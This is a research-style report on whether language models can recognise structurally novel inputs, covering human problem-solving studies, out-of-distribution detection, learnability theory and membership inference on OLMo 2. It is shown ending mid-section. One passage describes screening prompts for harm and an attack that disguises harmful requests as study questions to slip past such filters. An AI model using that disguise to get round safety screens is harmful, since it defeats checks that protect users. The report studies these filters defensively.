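# Can language models tell when a situation is genuinely unprecedented for them?

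## What it would mean for a situation to be unprecedented

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a collection of writing, now usually trillions of words, and then on examples of the tasks they want it to do. Its training distribution is the range of these texts and tasks, together with their relative frequencies. People use language models to answer customers, draft contracts and run software, and most of what they enter resembles something that appeared many times in the model's training. Occasionally a case does not, or the resemblance is only superficial. A careful clerk might stop and ask someone about such a case. Experiments can test whether language models detect the difference at all, but they make sense only once it is clear what "unprecedented" means.

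An online shop uses a language model to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and the order number, and asks for the £40 back. The model has processed hundreds of similar messages, and in nearly all of them the right response was to pay. This customer, however, is the company that makes the kettles and sells them to the shop, and under the supply contract it bears the cost of faulty goods. A refund would pay the supplier for its own defect. The model has the account record, which shows the company's name, but nothing in the message draws attention to it.

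An input's surface features are its wording, topic, names, format and sentence pattern. Its structure is the set of relations that determine which method or answer is right. In the shop's case, those relations are who sold the kettle to whom and who owes for the crack. The surface features and the structure can each be old or new, which gives four combinations.

| | Old structure | New structure |
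|---|---|---|
| **Old surface** | An ordinary refund request | The supplier's refund request |
| **New surface** | An ordinary refund request written as a sonnet | A liquidator's spreadsheet reclaiming a year of sales |

An unfamiliar surface can cause errors even when the usual procedure still applies, as the shop's does to the sonnet. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that models often fail mathematical questions in unfamiliar phrasing even when they can do the underlying task, and that rewording the questions helped even high-performing models. That paper calls the phrasing "structure", but this report counts it as surface. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points to older psychological work in which people also solved one version of a problem and failed another that was identical in structure.

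The liquidator's spreadsheet is hard and looks hard, so any check that reacts to odd-looking input might catch it. The supplier's request looks ordinary, so such a check would miss it. It also prompts a fluent, ready-made answer that would be correct in almost every case that looks the same. For these reasons, a situation is more dangerous when its structure is new but it looks familiar.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. In most questions of that form, a short distance means walking, but here the car has to come along. The models tested averaged 40% correct on the category of questions with a hidden physical constraint like this one. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to a failure to apply knowledge the models have, since they can state that a car wash requires a car. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found something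 similar with questions that are phrased like riddles but need no cleverness to answer. Models looked for an inventive solution because the question resembled one that calls for it, while people erred in the opposite direction.

### New word for word, old in its parts

The obvious definition of "unprecedented", "never seen in training", is close to useless for a model trained on trillions of words. If it means that the exact wording never occurred, most new sentences are unprecedented. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), for every run of consecutive tokens in Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the collection closed. About 5% of two-token runs were absent from the Pile, as were 98% of ten-token runs and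 100% of hundred-token runs. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) used a much smaller collection and found that 6% of word pairs and 31% of word triples were new.

Today's collections are larger, so the share of short runs that are new will have fallen. Long runs should still mostly be new. Merrill and colleagues calculate that nearly every run of 23 tokens or more ought to be new unless somebody copied it. In a sample from the Pile's own held-out text, 13.6% of documents shared a hundred-token run with the training portion. Apart from duplicates and boilerplate, though, any fairly long input is new word for word, including both the ordinary refund request and the supplier's.

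If an input instead counts as new only when its parts are new, almost nothing qualifies. Refunds, kettles, suppliers, and people on both sides of a transaction all appear many times in the training data.

Defining "unprecedented" geometrically does not solve the problem. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) represents data as points in a space of many dimensions and draws the boundary at the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. It claims that a model can do nothing reliable outside the hull because it can interpolate but not extrapolate. But in a space of many dimensions, hardly anything falls inside the hull. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that even routine test images from the same source as the training images lie outside it. Image classifiers still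 label most such images correctly, so being outside the hull does not by itself put a task beyond a model's ability. The paper concludes that only the training items themselves are unambiguously inside the distribution, which makes any wider boundary a matter of choice.

A workable definition of "unprecedented" has to specify a level of description. Described as "a customer reports a broken kettle", the supplier's message is old. Described as "the claimant is the party liable for the loss", it is new, or at least very rare among refund requests. A customer's surname may also be new if it never occurred in training, but that doesn't matter because changing the surname doesn't change the right answer. Changing who bears the loss reverses it, so the definition should use a level of description that includes liability. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for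 flagging inputs from a different distribution than the training data, similarly says that the application must determine what "distribution" means, and that for most tasks the word should refer to the labels, the answers a model chooses among. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about systems that learn by trial and error, also requires naming the component that changed between training and use.

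A case is unprecedented for a model if it differs from everything in training in the relations that determine the right answer, so that the answer to the nearest precedents no longer applies. Outsiders can rarely prove this strict structural novelty, because few developers publish their training data. Most experiments test a weaker kind, in which a structure that surely appeared somewhere in training is combined with surface details that nearly always came with a different structure. The car-wash question is an example. Training texts contain many cases of things that have to travel with their owner, but seldom in a question about whether to walk.

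Researchers also lack an accurate way to measure structural likeness automatically and at scale, according to *StructSim* (2026). The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, with similar texts getting similar numbers. In the paper's example, people judge several ideas for washing clothes with less water to be different because they work by different mechanisms. Their embeddings may still be similar because the ideas are all about laundry and water. Researchers therefore mostly build their test cases by hand, as psychologists did before them, and the quality of the evidence depends on how well they chose the one relation to change.

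### Newness, correctness and recognition

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether an input is new, whether the model handles it correctly, and whether the model recognises that it is new. A wrong answer on a strange problem doesn't prove that the model failed to notice the strangeness, though people often treat it as proof.

A model can be right about new inputs and wrong about familiar ones, as an example from Guérin and colleagues shows. They took an image classifier that labels small photographs with one of ten classes and brightened the test photographs in steps. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, then fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. Photographs at the first step are arguably unlike anything in training, yet the classifier still labeled four in five correctly. It also mislabeled about 6% of the unaltered photographs, although nothing about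 those was new. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs would therefore discard many correct answers and let those errors through.

Recognising that a situation is unprecedented is different from handling it correctly. Suppose the shop's model is instructed to pass every claim above £30 to a member of staff, who refuses the supplier's £40 claim. The outcome is right, but the model recognised nothing, because the amount triggered the referral. A model can also register that something has changed and still fail. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) ran AI agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, on pairs of tasks in which the second version had an altered environment. Success fell substantially on the altered versions. The study separates recognising the novelty from diagnosing it and from revising the strategy, and the agents that adapted better moved more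 reliably from each stage to the next. In some runs, the instructions disclose the exact change, which leaves nothing to recognise, so any remaining shortfall must lie in the handling. A model can also raise a false alarm, for example by treating the sonnet as a hard case.

If a model does recognise that a situation is unprecedented, the recognition could appear as an internal signal, which is a pattern in the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The model could also write that it has not met such a case before, or it could change its behaviour by checking a record it would normally skip, asking a question, declining to answer or referring the decision to a person. One of these signs can occur without the others. A model can write that a case is unusual and then process it exactly like the others, and an internal signal may have no effect on what the model writes or does.

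### Studies of people

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a large set of experiments on the same problem in people. He called it the Einstellung effect, in which a person applies a known solution to a similar-looking problem that needs a different one. Participants had to measure out an amount of water with three unmarked jars. In one problem, described in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, then pour off 3 twice. After several problems that can be solved this way, participants get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The same method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but it is simpler to take 3 from 23.

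*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) gives the full sequence. Six problems established the recipe, two more could be solved by either method, the ninth only by the short one, and the last two again by either. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first pair of either-way problems used the long recipe, which only wasted a little effort. The ninth problem matters for the supplier's refund because the familiar method fails there. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for example, the recipe gives 42. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) reports that many participants declared the ninth problem insoluble, while a control group that had not practised the recipe solved it quickly.

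In the memoir *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, Luchins recalls that the effect was so large that a member of the thesis committee thought the figures impossible. Luchins repeated the experiment in one of the doubter's own classes, and most of the students used the roundabout method. Luchins also claimed that practice problems beyond the first made no difference, but this has not held up. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) varied the number of practice problems from 0 to 40 among 81 students. The share who used the short method on both of the first either-way problems fell from 76% with no practice to 7% with forty problems. Success on the problem that requires the short method fell from 95% to 43%, but every student given ten practice problems still solved it, so the habit was hard to drop only after heavy practice.

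Chess players provide the clearest case of behaviour conflicting with a statement. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong players a position with a well-known win in five moves and a less familiar win in three, and asked for the shortest. All of them found the familiar win and then said they were looking for a quicker one. None of the players three standard deviations above the average found it. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking mostly at the squares involved in the solution they already had, though they were presumably sincere. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the familiar win no longer worked, every player found the short one, so expertise did at least let them see that the old solution had failed.

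In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. Both groups averaged between eight and nine piles. The undergraduates grouped problems by surface features, such as "blocks on inclined planes", while the doctoral students grouped problems that fall under the same law, such as conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

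For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects mentioned varied roughly independently of the law that applied. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by their objects. He also labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. When other students circled the words they used to judge how hard a problem was, experts and novices chose largely the same words. The experts' advantage lay in what they inferred from those words, for instance that no outside force acted between the state before and the state after.

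These were small samples, and the second study rests on individual sorters. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, note that the result often fails to replicate because it depends heavily on which problems the experimenter picks. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts judged mainly by deep structure, but that misleading surface similarity still clearly hurt their judgements. The human evidence therefore doesn't provide a standard of perfect recognition for judging models.

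### How researchers score a detector

Many experiments on models produce a number that measures how well some signal separates new inputs from old ones. Suppose a detector gives each refund request a score that is higher the more likely the request is to be new. Four unprecedented requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the shop flags everything above 0.55, it catches three of the four unprecedented requests, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five ordinary ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four unprecedented requests but raises the false-positive rate to 60%.

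To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of new requests caught against the share of old ones flagged by mistake, as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area equals the probability that a random new request scores above a random old one. In the example, four new requests and five old ones make 20 pairs, and the new request scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

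A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 may be of little use in practice, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare unprecedented cases are. If 20 requests in 10,000 are unprecedented, and the detector flags 75% of those and 20% of ordinary requests, staff will receive 15 unprecedented requests along with 1,996 ordinary ones.

The figure also depends on what the tester counted as new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector could recognise pictures of dogs as new. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier had not needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, a detector that reacts to odd wording could score nearly 1 on refund requests written in verse but only 0.5 on refund requests from suppliers.

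## What methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs actually measure

The detector that could barely tell dogs from cats comes from a field called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In the field's standard task, a detector starts with a sample of ordinary inputs, such as last year's refund requests. It then has to judge whether each new input comes from the same source or a different one. Its developers don't know in advance what the other source looks like or what share of the new inputs will come from it.

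Researchers classify departures from the training data by how they affect the correct label. In a covariate shift, the input changes but its label stays the same, as when a cartoon of a cat replaces a photograph of one. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class for which the model has no label, so a classifier with labels only for cats and dogs can't label an aeroplane correctly. A semantic shift is "near" if the new class resembles the old ones and "far" if it doesn't.

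The refund request written as a sonnet is a covariate shift, but the supplier's request fits neither category. Its right answer is a refusal, which the model already gives to some other customers, so no label is missing, but messages of this kind usually get a different answer. The standard tests were not designed for such cases.

### How detectors compute a score

Suppose a classifier sorts refund requests into "pay", "replace" and "refuse". It first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

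The simplest detectors use this confidence directly. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the likeliest label:

s(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

Here the largest probability is 0.94, and the detector flags a request if this number is low. Variants use the largest logit or the spread of the probabilities. Li and colleagues note that the original version is still highly competitive, despite many proposed replacements.

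Other detectors measure distance. Before its last step, a neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, its features. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average features μ_c of each training class c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features e(x), it computes the squared distance to the nearest class average:

d²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

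The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight where the training inputs vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second.

The remaining approach uses a generative model, which learns to produce inputs like its training data. Such a model assigns each input a probability p(x), or a density in the case of images, and the detector flags inputs for which it is low. Language models are generative models that build up the probability of a text token by token:

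log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each additional token lowers a text's total log-probability, so detectors usually divide the total by the text's length. Perplexity, a common way to express the result, is high for text the model predicts badly.

### The case against detectors built on classifiers

None of these numbers is the probability that an input came from a different source. Li and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach and that better formulas can't fix it. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. One trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane happens to share the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a small network to separate cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks,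 so a confidence threshold couldn't reliably separate dogs from trucks.

Confidence also drops for reasons unrelated to novelty. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure of the label even though the photographs are ordinary training material. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence-based detectors could distinguish these photographs from images of classes outside the training set, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also tested 14 image models on three collections of unfamiliar pictures. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

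Measuring distance fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar features. In the experiment with the AUROC of 0.537, the classifier labelled 95% of its aeroplanes, cats and trucks correctly, but the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. To measure how much error comes from features like these, Li and colleagues built an "oracle". They took the features of four classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. Even with labelled unfamiliar examples, which a detector can't count on having in use, the oracle couldn't separate the two cleanly on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the shortfall in its AUROC irreducible error. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier draws only flat boundaries and a curved one might do better.

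The Mahalanobis detector fell well short of the oracle, partly because most feature dimensions are irrelevant to any particular difference. When Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the unfamiliar images to keep only the most useful dimensions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the dimensions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. Choosing the right dimensions would therefore require knowing which difference matters before the case arrives. For the shop, that difference is who bears the cost of a faulty kettle, which can't be identified from ordinary refund requests.

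Larger models reduce the error because they learn more features from more varied pictures, but the error falls slowly as models grow. The largest model in the study, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest comparison. Some models did much better at detection, with hardly any change in accuracy, because their training had included the larger image collection from which the "unfamiliar" test pictures came.

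Ensemble detectors use disagreement among separately trained models as a sign of missing knowledge. This disagreement shrinks as the training data grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the models would all converge on one solution and agree even about aeroplanes, which they were not trained on. The detector would then flag no input as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues saw the beginning of this effect in a related method that estimates uncertainty about a single model's parameters. Its detection got worse as they added ordinary training data.

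Outlier exposure adds known outliers to the training data and teaches the model to be unsure about them. It improved detection of most of the new classes tested, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects. A language model trained this way might likewise become unsure about unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as writing a sonnet.

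Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The classifier put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did not do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it knew.

### How far the argument applies to language models

Much of this depends on how narrow the classifier's task is. A language model has to predict text of every kind, and distinguishing customers from suppliers helps it predict some of that text. It is therefore likely to have many features that a classifier with three labels would lack.

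Training for one narrow task can bring the problem back. Li and colleagues tested a version of BART, an older language model, that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar material. When set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, detectors based on the model's confidence also accepted about 95% of the pairs in a set built from image captions. That may be harmless, since the task is the same and only the genre differs. But the detectors also accepted more than 80% of the pairs in QNLI, a set that tests whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question, which BART had not learned to judge.

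Their criticism of generative models applies to language models more directly. By Bayes' rule, and up to a constant factor, the probability that an input is unfamiliar is

p(out | x) ∝ p(x | out) / p(x)

A model of ordinary inputs supplies only the denominator. The numerator requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with numbers on a line. Ordinary and unfamiliar numbers follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary numbers flags those far from 0 on either side and achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower likelihoods to larger numbers. It reaches 0.92, the best possible result, because larger numbers are more likely to be unfamiliar. With real images, degrading a model of ImageNet features also steadily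 improved its detection.

Generative models can even give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones, as several groups reported for image models in 2018 and 2019. This happens partly because some of these models capture correlations between neighbouring pixels better than the content of a picture. A high likelihood also doesn't mean that an input is common. In a normal distribution over 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, a point at the centre has the highest likelihood but resembles nothing in the data, because nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it.

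Some methods therefore measure typicality, meaning whether an input falls in the region that contains most of the data. The result still depends on which property someone chooses to measure. The central point is highly unusual in its distance from the middle but normal in the average of its coordinates, which is near 0 for almost every sample.

In another example from Li and colleagues, a collection of pictures contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that has learned how common each breed is may give any one dog a hundredth of the likelihood of any one cat, though neither animal is new. Rare surnames have the same effect in text. If one surname has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another of 1 in 1,000,000, swapping them in a refund request changes the likelihood of the message by a factor of a thousand but doesn't change the right answer.

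Likelihood could still carry some information about the supplier. A language model might give a refund request a lower probability after processing an account record that names a supplier. But the detector receives only the total, so it can't separate this effect from those of unusual names and phrasing.

### Detectors built for text

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in earlier text detectors, which average the features of all the tokens in a text and then measure the Mahalanobis distance of that average. In the paper's toy example, each text has two tokens with two features each. Ordinary texts combine a token near (1, 1) with one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts combine one near (−1, 1) with one near (1, −1), so they contain familiar coordinate values in new combinations. The detector can't separate the two kinds of text because both averages are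 close to (0, 0).

The detector learns a set of directions in feature space. For each direction, it computes an average that gives more weight to tokens pointing that way, then compares it with the same average over the training texts. The main part of the score is the sum of the squared differences over all directions.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a model they used to summarise BBC articles, and on a small English-to-French translation model. Text from other sources counted as "out", which for the summariser meant other news outlets, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of BBC articles, the method also accepted 13% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and almost none of the dialogues. It did much worse on translation, accepting about three quarters of the unfamiliar texts on average when it used the features of the input.

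In the same tests, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.42 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is worse than chance. Perplexity was calculated on the summaries the model wrote, so the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of unfamiliar articles than to those of familiar ones. Hofmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Stock sentences like that are easy to predict, which may partly explain the low AUROC.

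*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD detection to screen prompts for harm. Its reference set is about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections. The method computes three different embeddings of each new prompt and measures the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbours in the reference set. A statistical model fitted only to the measurements of safe prompts gives the final score.

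"Out" here means harmful, which is different from new, since a language model has usually seen plenty of insults in training. The method measures how far a prompt lies from a particular collection of acceptable prompts, and the score doesn't depend on the model being protected. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, OffensEval, it wrongly flagged only 2% of safe prompts.

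It does worse when harmful prompts have ordinary wording. On XSTest, which contains harmful questions written to resemble harmless ones, the better of the two versions reached an AUROC of only 0.68. Some older detectors did far worse than chance. One scored 0.14 on a set of malicious instructions, so in 86% of pairs it rated the harmful prompt as more ordinary than the safe one.

The table shows selected results from the two papers. The AP-OOD results use input features, and the *Trust the Typical* results come from one version of the method, used to screen prompts.

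| Ordinary inputs | Inputs counted as "out" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | Casual dialogues | 0.998 |
| BBC articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.975 |
| General translation data | Texts about information technology | 0.956 |
| General translation data | Legal texts | 0.632 |
| Safe prompts | Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 0.994 |
| Safe prompts | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.810 |
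| Safe prompts | Harmful questions in XSTest | 0.580 |

Ganguly and colleagues also tested the methods on pairs of chatbot responses, treating the response people preferred as ordinary and the one they rejected as out-of-distribution. The two responses can differ by a single word. Every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the data, because the preferred responses also contain a lot of profanity. They contrast this with an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions, which their method detected with an AUROC of 0.98. That is encouraging, but the attack puts every request into the same style, so the method may have detected the style.

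None of these tests includes a case like the supplier's, where the wording is familiar but a changed relation reverses the answer. The paired responses have familiar wording, but a rejected response doesn't necessarily contain a new relation. QNLI has a different relation, but its wording is different too.

An older experiment comes closer. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) removed whole classes from text collections before training a classifier, then used the removed texts as the unfamiliar inputs. These looked much like the remaining texts because they came from the same collections. In one collection, the label is the relation between two things named in a sentence, and they held out 35 of the 41 relations. But the sentence normally states the relation in words, whereas the supplier's message contains no hint of who owes for the crack.

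Xu and colleagues also tried to supply the missing numerator in Bayes' rule. They used GPT-3 to suggest further labels that might turn up, used a smaller model to write examples of them, and trained the classifier to be less confident on those examples than on real training texts. AUROC was on average 5.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes. Training on real examples of the held-out classes worked much better still, so examples generated from guessed labels are only a partial substitute.

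All the models in these detection tests are small by current standards. Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on a model of the same general type as today's chatbots, but it had only 160 million parameters. They say larger models are harder to test because developers keep the training data secret, the data is so broad that it is hard to find anything outside it, and training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as the ordinary one.

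### What ordinary examples can teach a detector

The failures so far could be faults of particular methods. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when any method could succeed if it learns from ordinary examples alone. Let A(S) be the detector that an algorithm A produces from a sample S of n ordinary examples, and let R be its average error on the mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

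E[R(A(S)) − inf_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here inf_h R(h) is the lowest error that any available detector h could reach. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If every combination is allowed, no algorithm can do this. The main obstacle is overlap: when the same input can come from either source, accepting it is wrong in one case and flagging it is wrong in the other. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be learned from ordinary examples. The supplier's message is an example of overlap if the detector receives only the message, because an ordinary customer could have written the same words. Including the account record removes the overlap.

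Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For standard fully connected networks, it then becomes learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Texts up to a fixed length form a finite set, but the set is so large that a guarantee about ever larger samples has little practical value. In far shifts, where a minimum gap separates ordinary from unfamiliar inputs, a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data will succeed with enough examples, under suitable conditions. Near shifts may be unlearnable, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of them open. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for detectors judged by AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose a threshold.

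Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, it isn't enough that ordinary and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions. But detection becomes learnable if there is also a minimum gap between the two kinds of input, or if the density of either kind also changes smoothly from point to point. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have properties like these.

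This view is more hopeful than that of Li and colleagues, but the two are compatible, because the size of a gap depends on the features used to measure it. The supplier's request is close to the ordinary ones when the features capture only wording, but far from them when the features record who owes for the damage. We would need experiments to find out whether a language model's internal features separate such cases.

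## Whether a trace remains of what a model was trained on

Training on a text adjusts a model's parameters slightly, which tends to raise the probability the model later gives that text. If this increase were large and lasting, its absence would mark a text as new, and the model might use that to recognise new inputs.

Membership inference means judging from a trained model whether its training data included a particular text. Researchers mostly use it to investigate copyright, privacy and leaked test questions, but it also shows how strong a trace training leaves. Many tests of it are flawed because they treat texts from before the end of the model's training as members and later texts as non-members, so the two groups also differ in topic and style. On several published benchmarks, programs with no access to the model separated the groups better than the best membership inference methods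 did.

### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this flaw by controlling the training data themselves. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the order in which the model processes it. Training has two stages, the first on 4 trillion tokens and the second on 50 billion more. The researchers repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced some passages with their own documents. The institute's original run served as the counterfactual, showing what the model would be like without those documents.

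The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, were similar in length, and were about equally difficult for the model before the second stage. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The main results cover the 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was added only once and neither document shared a run of 40 or more words with the earlier training data.

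For each document d, Banaei and colleagues computed a gain:

g(d) = L_new(d) − L_original(d)

L is the average log-probability per token under the new run and the original run respectively. The inserted documents gained on average 0.0221 more than their partners, so a single exposure made each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

A trace therefore exists, but it varies too much between documents to identify most of them. Even with the exact counterfactual for comparison, the AUROC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the method caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 2 documents in 1,000 were in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

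Outside such an experiment, nobody has an exact counterfactual. The table shows how the results change with a worse comparison model or none. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that a whole collection was in the training data.

| Model used for comparison | AUROC | Inserted documents caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
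|---|---|---|---|
| Original run (exact counterfactual) | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model before the second stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None | 0.517 to 0.566 | 1.6% at most | not given |

Without a comparison model, every method scored within 0.07 of chance. These methods mostly measure how predictable a text is, which depends far more on the text itself than on whether it appeared once in the training data. Collections of documents are easier to detect because differences between individual documents average out, but the tester also needs similar documents that were certainly not in the training data.

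The average trace of a scientific paper grew in proportion to the number of copies inserted. With the exact counterfactual and a 1% false-positive rate, the method detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

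Traces also fade. By the end of the run, documents inserted in the first sixth kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Late documents kept more of theirs, but their peaks were smaller because the training procedure makes smaller and smaller adjustments as it proceeds. As a result, early and late documents ended with similar traces. The further training that turns the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect, although the AUROC fell to 0.697.

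The table's last row applies to a model in use, which has its own probabilities but no second model for comparison. The best method in that row compared each token's log-probability with the average expected under the model's own distribution at that position, and reached only 0.566. A check based on output probabilities alone would therefore rarely distinguish a document the model was trained on once from a similar one it was never trained on. The shop's model also can't pool evidence across refund requests, because each request needs its own decision.

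A model may still have a way to tell. OLMo 2 1B is very small by current standards, and a larger model might retain more from one exposure. Banaei and colleagues also used only the probabilities the model gives to a text, but its internal activations may carry information that those probabilities don't reflect. Telling one exposure from none is also the hardest version of the task. The shop's model was trained on hundreds of variants of the ordinary refund request, so it needs to tell hundreds of exposures from none.

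### How accuracy varies with exposure

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied facts instead of documents, using three larger versions of OLMo 2 (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters). They took names of people, places and academic concepts from public databases and counted each name's exact matches in the whole pretraining collection, a method that misses paraphrases and alternative names. Another model then wrote four-option questions from passages in the training data. For unseen facts, the researchers used questions about news events after 25 March 2025, the cutoff they set for these models.

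Accuracy depended strongly on how often a name occurred. The 7B model correctly answered 87% of questions about the most frequent names, compared with 54% for names that occurred exactly once. The 32B model scored 92% and 68%. All four scores are far above the 25% expected from random choice, but the options probably contain clues to the answer, since the 32B model still scored 42% and 61% on two sets of questions about later events.

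Ye and colleagues also showed the models their own answers and asked whether each was correct. They report that the 32B model's verdicts were right 84% and 80% of the time on seen facts, but only about as often as chance on unseen ones. There are two reasons to doubt this contrast.

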